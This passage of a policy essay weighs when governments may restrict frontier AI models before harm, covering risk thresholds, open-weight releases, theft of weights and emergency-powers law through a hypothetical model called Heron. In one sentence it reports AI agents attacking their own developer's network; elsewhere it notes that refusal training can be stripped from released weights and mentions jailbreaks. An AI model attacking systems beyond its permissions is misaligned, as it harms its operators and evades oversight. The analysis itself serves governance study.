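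Kaur also calculates how much reassurance a clean test gives. Suppose testers want to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or 0.5%. If they see no harmful answers in 138 prompts, the odds of the higher rate fall by half. If the question is whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, even 520 clean prompts reduce the odds by less than a quarter. Officials who first thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of about 43%. For very rare failures, no test of practical size can provide much reassurance.

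A government would therefore have to estimate *p* from several kinds of evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that no single benchmark can determine whether a model poses an intolerable level of risk. It proposes combining test results in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one step of an attack changes the estimate for the whole attack.

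### The value of keeping a choice open

The comparison so far assumes that officials decide only once. In practice they can often decide again later with better information, which matters a great deal when one of the choices is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, developed this idea separately. Henry considered a highway around Paris that might destroy public forests. Planners who spare a forest can still cut it down later, but they can't bring it back once it is destroyed. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

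Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Heron's developer is thinking of publishing the weights. There is a 90% chance that this would bring society $1 billion in benefits and a 10% chance that it would cause $8 billion in damage, so publishing now gains $0.1 billion on average. Suppose also that a three-month study would reveal which outcome to expect, but that the delay would lose a tenth of the benefits. Publishing only if the study is reassuring gains $0.81 billion on average. Waiting is much better because the developer can use the new information, an advantage that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, calls "quasi-option value".

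The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has used this idea to defend precaution. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he argues that regulators facing an irreversible loss of unknown size and likelihood should be willing to pay to keep the ability to prevent it. He calls this "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes it as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. A 30-day order against Heron would be such a premium, as would the stockpiling that Neustadt and Fineberg preferred in the swine flu case.

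Opponents of early action can use the same reasoning, because policies can be hard to reverse too. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses it to argue against regulating AI before it is clear where problems arise. The argument applies well to emergency declarations, which tend to persist, but less well to the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, which the department lifted within weeks. Option value is therefore a stronger reason for a brief suspension that actually ends than for a declaration that may not.

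How people learn about the danger also matters. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) finds that faster adoption is generally better if regulators can discover harms only by watching people use AI, especially if adoption is reversible. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time.

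Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They prove that a limit on how fast a technology can grow, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case, even if the company knows more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks. Going slowly now preserves the option of stopping later. Yet with hindsight, they think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from building them.

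A delay is easier to defend when officials can say what they expect to learn from it. A month would be long enough to repeat the waterworks test, but officials could not learn how many customers would try to misuse Heron, however long they waited.

### Precaution has risks too

Sunstein has also criticized precaution, arguing in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that a strict precautionary principle rules out every option because restrictions create risks of their own. In his 2008 essay he added that any loss is irreversible in a sense. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can go back and use the oil during those years.

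The same is true of restricting AI. An order that keeps Heron away from the engineers who repair waterworks may leave the waterworks more exposed to other attackers. Officials should count that risk as part of *C*. If they count only the company's lost sales, they will underestimate the harm early action can do.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the risks of acting and not acting are often unequal. For example, saving energy can replace some offshore drilling without creating any comparable danger. The argument is therefore much stronger for low-risk precautions, such as helping waterworks repair a known flaw, than for riskier ones, such as taking a widely used model offline.

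In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophe because people fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss should count, and because regulators sometimes don't know the probabilities. Critics of AI regulation have used his work to argue for waiting, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that he supports a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can calculate its likelihood.

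### Where the calculation breaks down

Experts may disagree enormously about the value of *p* in the formula. If one puts the chance of an attack at 0.1% and another at 10%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of Heron's 2% threshold. Knowing the threshold still helps a little, because they only have to agree on whether the chance is above 2%.

Extreme losses cause a different problem, because the formula could then justify an order against almost any frontier model. If *L* is $1,000 trillion and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to one in 500,000, a chance too small for any test to distinguish from zero. There are good reasons to use a lower threshold for some disasters. Richardson notes that people who dislike risk will act at lower probabilities than the simple ratio suggests, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when a risk spreads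 exponentially, the costs of delay often multiply while the costs of early action only add up. But a useless measure isn't worthwhile however large the possible loss, so officials who cite the risk of extinction should also have to explain how their particular order would reduce it and why a cheaper one would not do.

The formula also treats every alarm as a separate event, although people remember earlier ones. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) assigns dollar values to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose $10 worth of work by responding, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so the boy should shout if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. As many as nine in ten of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

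Roulston and Smith found that if false alarms make people less likely to respond, the best threshold for a warning could be much higher than *C*/*L*. In one case, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cut average costs by more than half. The saving was below 5% when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, which may be closer to the situation with AI catastrophes. A binding order also depends less on trust than a weather warning does, as Anthropic's quick compliance in June showed. But after several false alarms, a waterworks manager might ignore advice to repair a flaw. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish probabilities, which would also make sense for AI testing bodies. If officials say that the chance of an attack is 3%, people have less reason to feel misled when no attack comes.

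Finally, the formula adds everyone's losses together, but different people bear them. If Heron's developer paid the whole $1 billion cost of an order but bore only 5% of the losses from an attack, its own threshold would be 40%, compared with 2% for society as a whole. A family that drinks the town's water and never uses Heron might want the order at almost any probability. A false alarm might bankrupt a small company whose product depends on Heron. The officials who decide bear neither loss, but they would probably be blamed more for ignoring a warning before an attack than for an unnecessary suspension. Making the government compensate customers after a false alarm would give officials a reason to take customers' losses seriously, though it might also make officials too slow to act.

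## Does the spread of model weights justify acting before harm?

Once somebody posts a copy of Heron online in May, an order against its developer can prevent almost none of the damage. Officials could not have known in April whether anyone would attack a waterworks, but they could have known that they would lose the power to stop Heron when its weights got out. The spread of weights might therefore be a trigger for emergency measures, separate from both test results and harm.

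### Why nobody can recall weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 3 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

A company that keeps its weights private runs every request on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban customers or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June. It gives up these options if it publishes the weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can pass it on. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration,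 gives the example of the French company Mistral, which published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

Most safeguards disappear when a model's weights spread. Classifiers and monitoring run on the company's servers, so they don't come with the download. The model's training to refuse harmful requests does, but anyone with the weights can undo it with further training. This takes far less skill and computing power than building a model, and one person can share the altered copy with everyone else. Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

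### Release and theft

A company that releases weights deliberately usually announces a date. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For 12 days, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. A government with authority over the company could have ordered a delay during that time.

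Theft, unlike publication, comes without notice, and the company may discover it late or never. OpenAI took days to notice its own agents attacking its network in July, and a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to hide. Published weights also reach everyone, including defenders, while stolen weights may stay with one government that has the money and skill to use them well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen American models to its own ends. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, published an argument that the greater risk is the theft of unreleased internal models, which outsiders may not know exist.

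An order to the developer comes too late once the weights have been stolen. A more useful trigger would be credible evidence that an intruder has reached the systems holding them. Officials could then order the company to disconnect those systems for a few days. They would not have to predict the intruder's plans, and the disruption would be modest if customers could keep using the model through other systems. Prevention would be better still, but secure data centres take years to build while models advance in months (War on the Rocks, 2025). *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for Washington to treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility.

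### A trigger that is neither a test result nor a harm

The argument for treating release as a trigger is that an order works only while someone who will obey it holds all the copies. Publication can't be undone, whereas officials can lift a delay at any time, so a delay lets them decide later. An order issued after publication prevents so little that, by the break-even formula, it is worth issuing only if the probability of an attack is much higher.

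An announced release is also easy to verify, because anyone can read the company's announcement, whereas few people could check a classified test. But companies often publish harmless models, so officials would also need some capability evidence to justify emergency measures. The approaching release is a reason to accept weaker evidence than they would require for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where they can still correct a mistake later.

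### How much warning does a closed model give?

NTIA wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Several groups have now measured this gap.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' overall scores on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Someone who started preparing on the day Fable 5.1 reached that score would have had 64 days before anyone could download a model with the same score.

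The gap between open-weight and closed models is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and in the simulated attack it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

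The table applies these gaps to Heron, assuming that testers found its ability on 1 March, it went on sale on 1 April, and it was the first model to have the ability.

| Gap | An open-weight model matches Heron | Warning if officials learn on 1 March | Warning if officials learn on 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (overall, Kimi at release, Raschka) | Early June | 3 months | 3 days |
| 93 days (overall, 3 December, Raschka) | Early July | 4 months | 1 month |
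| 4 to 7 months (cyber, AISI) | August to November | 5 to 8 months | 2 to 5 months |
| 6 to 7 months (cyber, Epoch AI) | October to November | 7 to 8 months | 4 to 5 months |

The last two rows fit Heron best because its dangerous ability is in cybersecurity. Every row gains a month of warning if the company tests early and reports quickly, but a government that hears late can lose nearly all of its warning time.

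These numbers depend on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions but four to six months on public ones, which suggests that public benchmarks overstate the ability of open-weight models. Raschka notes that the companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, but this gives the government more warning only if the companies tell it. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict when open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber ability that it saw in Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April.

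Even so, the spread of model weights bears on the June dispute over Fable 5. By 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5 went on sale, anyone could download Kimi, a model with a higher overall score on Raschka's index. That comparison doesn't show that Kimi is equally good at cyberattacks, but it does suggest that restricting a closed model gives defenders months to prepare, and that the benefit depends on how they use that time.

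### From monitoring to an exemption

In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to restrict open-weight models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and to set indicators, thresholds and possible responses in advance. It also acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks, and that evidence for a restriction might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models.

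The advice was reasonable for the models of 2024, but circumstances have changed. AISI has since recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has measured, open-weight models have followed closed ones within months, and the best open-weight models come from China. NTIA's method of watching closed models to predict open ones has held up better than its conclusion.

American policy has been slow to respond to the spread of model weights. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed AI companies its framework for voluntary testing, which reportedly exempted open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that such models might still face review if their abilities advanced sharply (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). By 13 August the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful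 open-weight models in the testing (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Open-weight models should not be exempt from testing before release, because testing is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. An article in Tech Policy Press called banning open-weight models a terrible idea, but argued that this is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk.

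### Research, defence and added risk

The best-known defence of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July 2026 signed by more than 200 companies and organisations. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws a developer would miss. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, had to use an open-weight model in July. AISI also relies on access to weights for some of its safety research.

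A short delay would preserve most of these benefits, especially if the developer gave vetted researchers and defenders the weights first. The letter is weaker where the signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If nobody can reverse a release, protections triggered by demonstrated harm will start after the developer has lost control of the weights.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never sought a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". SiliconANGLE reported that he wants compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from restrictions on free competitors, which is a reason to be wary of its advice. But it would be hard to dismiss a test as protectionism if it applied equally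 to Anthropic's own models.

A second objection is that one more release adds little risk if similar models are already available. This is often true. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, 27 days after the higher-scoring Kimi became available to download. Unless Ergo had a dangerous skill that Kimi lacked, an order blocking its release would have protected almost nobody.

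The objection doesn't apply to the first model to cross a dangerous threshold. It could also be used to justify a long series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, that together add a lot of risk. Officials could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed threshold as well as with its latest rival. A model that offers an existing ability much more cheaply can also add to the risk by letting attackers try more often. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far.

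### Releases beyond a national order

The US government can't order Moonshot to keep its weights private. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions on Chinese developers were "on the table", and there were proposals to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put any of these developers on its main trade blacklist for copying American models. Amodei thought banning the use of Chinese models would miss the point, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). An essay in Just Security warned that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push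 the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

This objection limits the trigger but doesn't defeat it. If an American developer were about to publish a frontier model, an order could gain at most the time until a foreign developer published an equal one, roughly two to seven months based on the gaps above. It could be less, because distillation can help a foreign developer catch up. The delay is still worthwhile if defenders use it, and officials should lift the order once a foreign equal appears.

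### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

American courts presume that an order forbidding speech in advance is unconstitutional, so a developer ordered not to publish model weights would probably argue that they are speech. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to NTIA, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

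People who take this view rely on lawsuits over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, needed the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program, and the department refused. A federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, but other courts adopted similar reasoning.

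Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases don't cover weights, because programmers can read source code but even experts can't read the billions of numbers in a model's weights, which mainly serve to instruct a machine. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that giving someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but nobody would call the padlock speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that the First Amendment should not protect weights.

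Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, since a restriction might violate the rights of people who need the weights to use a model, and a person might publish weights as a protest. In the second case, the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary. His distinction between code and weights is persuasive, but the courts have yet to settle the matter. The policy writer Dean Ball, in a post reprinted in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called the First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI. The government would have its best chance in court if it briefly delayed the release of one model and left the developer free to publish its research papers. An order to disconnect systems during a theft would avoid the First Amendment problem, because the developer is not trying to publish anything.

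### What an emergency could still do after weights have spread

Officials who miss the chance to stop Heron can still use the resilience measures that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, such as paying people to find software flaws and screening orders for synthetic genetic material. They could also pay for engineers to repair the waterworks' control software, disconnect pumps from the internet and put more operators on night shifts.

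Repairs would have to be fast. Epoch AI researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For about $1,000 each, they turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases. A software maker that publishes a fix weeks before delivering it may be helping attackers, and a waterworks that updates its systems once a year would be badly exposed. Closed models can help because, as AISI describes it, the gap between open and closed models gives defenders with access to the strongest closed ones time to prepare. The June order was so damaging because it cut off vetted defenders.

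The government could also act against the computers that run the copies. Few criminals own enough hardware for a model with 3 trillion weights, so many would have to rent it. NTIA observed that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests are more likely to work. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks that controls can still work after publication if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. An emergency order could require cloud companies to refuse to run Heron or to report customers who try. That would not stop a foreign state with its own data centres, and it would become less effective over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier models within a year or less.

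## How imminent must a threat be before emergency powers apply?

Officials need legal authority to delay a model's release or to make cloud companies refuse to host a leaked model. Emergency laws usually set two conditions, imminence and necessity. Imminence means that the threat is close enough, in time or in certainty, to justify exceptional measures. Necessity means that ordinary powers are inadequate and that the measure goes no further than the threat demands. Legislators have worded the imminence condition in very different ways, and sometimes left it out, so a test result that satisfies one statute may not satisfy another.

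### Four statutes and one test result

Consider Heron in March, after the waterworks test but before its release.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the law behind most American sanctions. Its opening section, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 1701*, lets the President deal with "any unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy once he has declared a national emergency over it. The section does not require that harm has already occurred or limit how far off it may be, so Heron's test could be enough on that point.

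The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", which is difficult to show for Heron, an American model that Americans tested in America. A president could reply that the threat comes from the foreign hackers who would use it, and saying so may largely satisfy the requirement. When Trump imposed tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China in February 2025, he stated in each order that the source of the threat lay substantially abroad, according to a court opinion on FindLaw.

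However, that statement would limit what he could do next. The Act's powers cover dealings in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, and the President may use them only against the threat he has declared. An order to keep Heron from a foreign army would fit these limits, but an order to keep it from a customer in Ohio would fit much less well, even though that customer could poison the same town. Congress had reason to be strict, because presidents had used an older wartime law for purposes as varied as discouraging gold hoarding and taxing all imports, as Elsea recounts in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Even so, LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* places the Act among the more promising existing powers over such models.

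The Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief, includes both triggers debated for AI, since it allows one kind of declaration before harm occurs and another only afterwards. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 5122*, an "emergency" is any occasion when the President determines that states need federal help to save lives or "to lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe", while a "major disaster" is an event that he determines causes sufficiently severe damage. A major disaster declaration is also harder to obtain because it requires a request from a governor or tribal leader, whereas the President can sometimes declare an emergency alone, according to FEMA's *Stafford Act*.

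Until 1988, the definition of an emergency was a list that included hurricanes and explosions and ended with "other catastrophe", according to a note in the US Code on GovInfo. Congress replaced the list with "any occasion or instance", which is broad enough to cover Heron's test. The declaration would let the President send engineers and money to the waterworks, but it does not include the power to give orders, so Heron's developer could carry on with the launch.

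Workplace safety law has a stricter test. The Secretary of Labor can issue an emergency standard immediately, without public comment, if employees "are exposed to grave danger" from harmful substances or "from new hazards" and the standard is necessary to protect them (*Florida Peach Growers Association Inc v. United States Department of Labor*, OpenJurist). Judges called this an "extraordinary power" for "limited situations" in an opinion printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1988).

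Because the statute is written in the present tense, it requires that people already be exposed to the danger. A chemist can show in a laboratory that a solvent is toxic, but a sealed drum of it in a warehouse exposes nobody. Heron in March was like the sealed drum. By April, any customer who knew the trick could use the model to attack a waterworks, so the people who worked there were arguably exposed. The statute protects only employees and therefore could not serve as a general power over AI. But an AI law could sensibly copy its requirement of both a dangerous property and actual exposure, which match ability and access, the first two of the four conditions for harm.

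Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act* (2004) gives ministers the widest powers of the four. Their emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating property and banning specified activities. Before making any, ministers must be satisfied that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". The Act's definition of an emergency includes an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare. A situation qualifies if it "may cause" loss of life, illness or disruption to the water supply.

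Together, these clauses cover more than they first seem to. The emergency must be about to occur, but the emergency is the threatening situation, which can exist before any damage. If the existence of a model that can take over a waterworks is a situation that may cause illness, the emergency was already "occurring" in March. A judge might well find that reading too clever, since it would also make every chemical plant an emergency. The Act's other conditions do more to restrain ministers. The regulations must be necessary, the need for them must be urgent, and their effect must be in due proportion to the emergency. They lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then. Regulations to deal with Heron would probably have failed the urgency condition in March, because nobody outside the company was about to get hold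 of the model.

In June 2026 an MP told Parliament that Britain had "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre and called for one that ministers could press on "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Britain has no standing power of that kind, but emergency regulations might give ministers a similar power for a month at a time.

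### A threat to the life of the nation

Human rights treaties contain the most demanding language. They let a government derogate from, or formally suspend, some of the rights it has promised to respect. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits this in a public emergency "which threatens the life of the nation", if the government has officially proclaimed the emergency and does only what the situation strictly requires. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Atlas of Torture quotes, is very similar and also mentions war.

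Governments could issue most orders against a model without a derogation, because they can restrict trade, and to some extent publication, without suspending any right. They would need a derogation to detain a company's engineers without charge. The treaties are useful here mainly because judges applying them have had to decide what "imminent" means.

Under one expert reading of Article 4, governments could not act on a capability finding alone. Thirty-one specialists in international law met at Siracusa, Italy, in 1984 and drew up principles on derogation. They wrote that the danger must be "actual or imminent" and that no measure may rest "merely" on "an apprehension of potential danger". A model that could help someone cause harm, with no sign that anyone will use it that way, is close to an example of potential danger. But the Siracusa Principles do not bind governments, and European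 judges have been more permissive.

The main case is *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2009. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. Al-Qaeda had not attacked Britain, and in October 2001 a minister told Parliament that there was no immediate intelligence of a specific threat. Nine Law Lords, sitting as the country's highest court, ruled on the detentions in 2004, and eight accepted that there was an emergency. Public Law for Everyone's *Belmarsh and the UK constitution #2* (2013) describes them as combining two judgments, that an attack was likely enough and that it would be catastrophic enough, which is close to multiplying an attack's probability by its severity.

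Lord Hope, one of the eight, did not think an attack was imminent, but he thought the threat itself amounted to an emergency because the consequences of an attack would be so appalling. He also observed that terrorists strike without warning, so there may never be a time when anyone can say an attack is about to happen. In effect, he recognised two grades of emergency, the threat itself and a more serious one that would begin when an attack was close.

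Lord Hoffmann dissented because of the kind of harm involved, not because he thought the danger too remote. He accepted that there was credible evidence of a serious threat, but reasoned that terrorists could kill many people without endangering "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community". The real threat to the life of the nation, he said, came "from laws such as these". By his standard, poisoning a town would be a terrible crime but not a national emergency, however imminent it was. An engineered pandemic might qualify if it stopped hospitals, courts and Parliament from working.

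Before the European court, the detainees argued that the emergency was neither actual nor imminent, that it was not temporary, and that no other European state had derogated. The judges rejected all three arguments. They held that imminence cannot be so narrow "as to require a State to wait for disaster to strike", and that the British authorities could reasonably fear an attack at any time without warning. The judges relied mainly on what the government knew when it derogated, although they noted that the London bombings of 2005 had shown the danger to be real. The detainees still won, because the government had detained only foreigners although British citizens posed a threat too.

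People who favour early action could cite this judgment with some justification, because it rejects the idea that a government must wait for a serious incident. But the British evidence went well beyond capability. As Lord Hope summarised it, al-Qaeda had shown in America what it could do, there were people in Britain with the will and the ability to mount similar attacks, and intelligence pointed to preparations, including work on weapons of mass destruction. Heron's March test was evidence of an ability, but not of anyone intending to use it. Some officials thought even the British evidence was too weak. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner said that general appeals to an increased risk were not enough, and that the government would have to show detailed information pointing to "a real and imminent danger".

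### Soon, or the last chance?

A threat can be imminent because the attack will come soon, or because the chance to stop it will soon be gone. International lawyers have argued over these two readings for decades, since a state that strikes first has to justify the strike as self-defence.

The older reading of imminence comes from an incident in 1837, when British militia from Upper Canada crossed the Niagara River to the American shore and set adrift the Caroline, a vessel that rebels were using. It went over the Falls. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that Britain would have to show an instant and overwhelming necessity, leaving "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. *The Law of the Day* separates this into three requirements: necessity, proportionality and imminence. Lawyers who follow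 Webster take imminence to mean closeness in time. Waiting until the last moment allows the most time for diplomacy to work, or for a suspected attacker to turn out to be harmless.

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, proposed a different test in 2003. He applied it to Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites in *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Lieber Institute, 2025). On his view, a state may strike first if its adversary has irrevocably decided to attack, has the capability to do so, and will soon be impossible to stop. The test does not depend on the date of the planned attack. If an enemy plans to use a weapon next year but will bury it this week where no bomb can reach it, the defender's last chance to act is this week. The US government has reasoned similarly. Attorney General Eric Holder said in 2012 that a president need not wait for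 "some theoretical end-stage of planning".

Schmitt concluded that Israel's attack failed the traditional test, but that lawyers could make a respectable case for it under his own test if they read each condition generously. Iran had no nuclear weapon, so he stretched "capability" to cover a weapon it was likely to acquire soon. He also thought that a government that keeps threatening to destroy another should bear the risk that others will take its words at face value.

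His critics dispute that this is lawful or wise. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts at most four states that have claimed such a right, against the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which has repeatedly rejected it. The essay also notes that Schmitt required an actual capability to attack when he rejected Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine in 2022, but by 2025 he accepted a likely future one, and it was unclear whether "near-term" meant a week or a year. A standard this loose makes both honest mistakes and pretexts more likely. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that dropping the time element makes self-defence virtually the same as preventive war. According to Just Security, Israel later appeared to claim another "last window" for further strikes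 on Iran, which suggests that the first strikes had not been its last chance to act.

The critics have the stronger argument about war, but the last-chance reading of imminence suits AI models better than it suits bombing. Officials in June 2025 had to guess when Iran might move a weapon underground, while a company that plans to publish a model's weights usually announces the date. Delaying a release by mistake also costs money and can end in a month, whereas a mistaken air strike kills people. The complaint about "near-term" still applies to AI, so an official who says that time is running out should have to name the event that will end the government's ability to act and say when it is due.

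The requirement of intent is harder to apply to AI. Even lawyers who accept the non-temporal reading require proof that the adversary has committed itself to attack, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Heron's developer does not want to poison anyone, and an order would restrict the company because of what strangers might do. Disaster law does not require intent, since hurricanes have none. A dangerous model falls between these cases, because it does harm only if a person misuses it or if it takes a harmful step on its own. It would be unreasonable to demand proof that a particular criminal had decided to misuse the model, but reasonable to ask for some evidence that people would try, such as the possible bioweapons attempts that Amodei said Anthropic had blocked.

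The strikes on Iran cut off international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so claims that the attack was necessary became harder to check (Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025)). A badly drafted AI order could have a similar effect if it stopped researchers from testing a model as well as customers from using it. An order against Heron should preserve testers' access so that they can check whether the alarm was justified.

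### When ordinary powers would do

Even a threat that is certain and only hours away may not justify emergency powers, because ordinary powers may be enough to deal with it. In a 1969 report on Greece, the European Commission of Human Rights said that an emergency exists only if the normal restrictions allowed by the Convention are "plainly inadequate". The British Act sets a much lower bar. Emergency regulations count as necessary if existing legislation "might be insufficiently effective", or if ministers cannot find out whether it applies without risking serious delay. Under that wording, legal confusion can itself be a reason for emergency powers, which matters for AI because the law on it is confused.

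The June order against Anthropic shows that an emergency declaration is unnecessary when an ordinary power is enough. The Commerce Department used a power over trade, and both models were offline the same evening, so declaring a national emergency would have added nothing that day. If a court had struck down the order while a real danger continued, a declaration would have been necessary, because a power that officials cannot lawfully use is not adequate. An export restriction might also have been inadequate against OpenAI's July tests. Officials who invoke necessity should therefore say which ordinary power they considered and why it would fail. A British minister accepted a similar requirement in February 2026 when explaining a proposed power to give companies national security directions. The directions would have to be "necessary and proportionate", and ministers would likely have to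 consider whether other means could achieve the same result, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43*.

The British government lost in 2004 on proportionality, the other half of necessity. The Law Lords objected that the detention scheme ignored British suspects, let foreign suspects leave and continue their activities abroad, and was broad enough to catch people with no connection to al-Qaeda. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had a similar defect. He barred foreigners from using Fable 5, although an American could have used the jailbreak as easily as a Canadian. American courts do not apply the European test, but its logic is sound, because an order that leaves much of a threat untouched is hard to describe as strictly required, even when the threat is real.

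The duration of an emergency also affects proportionality. The United Nations Human Rights Committee says that derogations must be exceptional and temporary. The European Court of Human Rights has never required an emergency to be temporary, and it accepted one in Northern Ireland that lasted many years. But it does consider an emergency's length when deciding whether the response is proportionate. An order against Heron that is reasonable for the month it takes to repair the waterworks would therefore become harder to defend each month afterwards, even if the model remained as capable.

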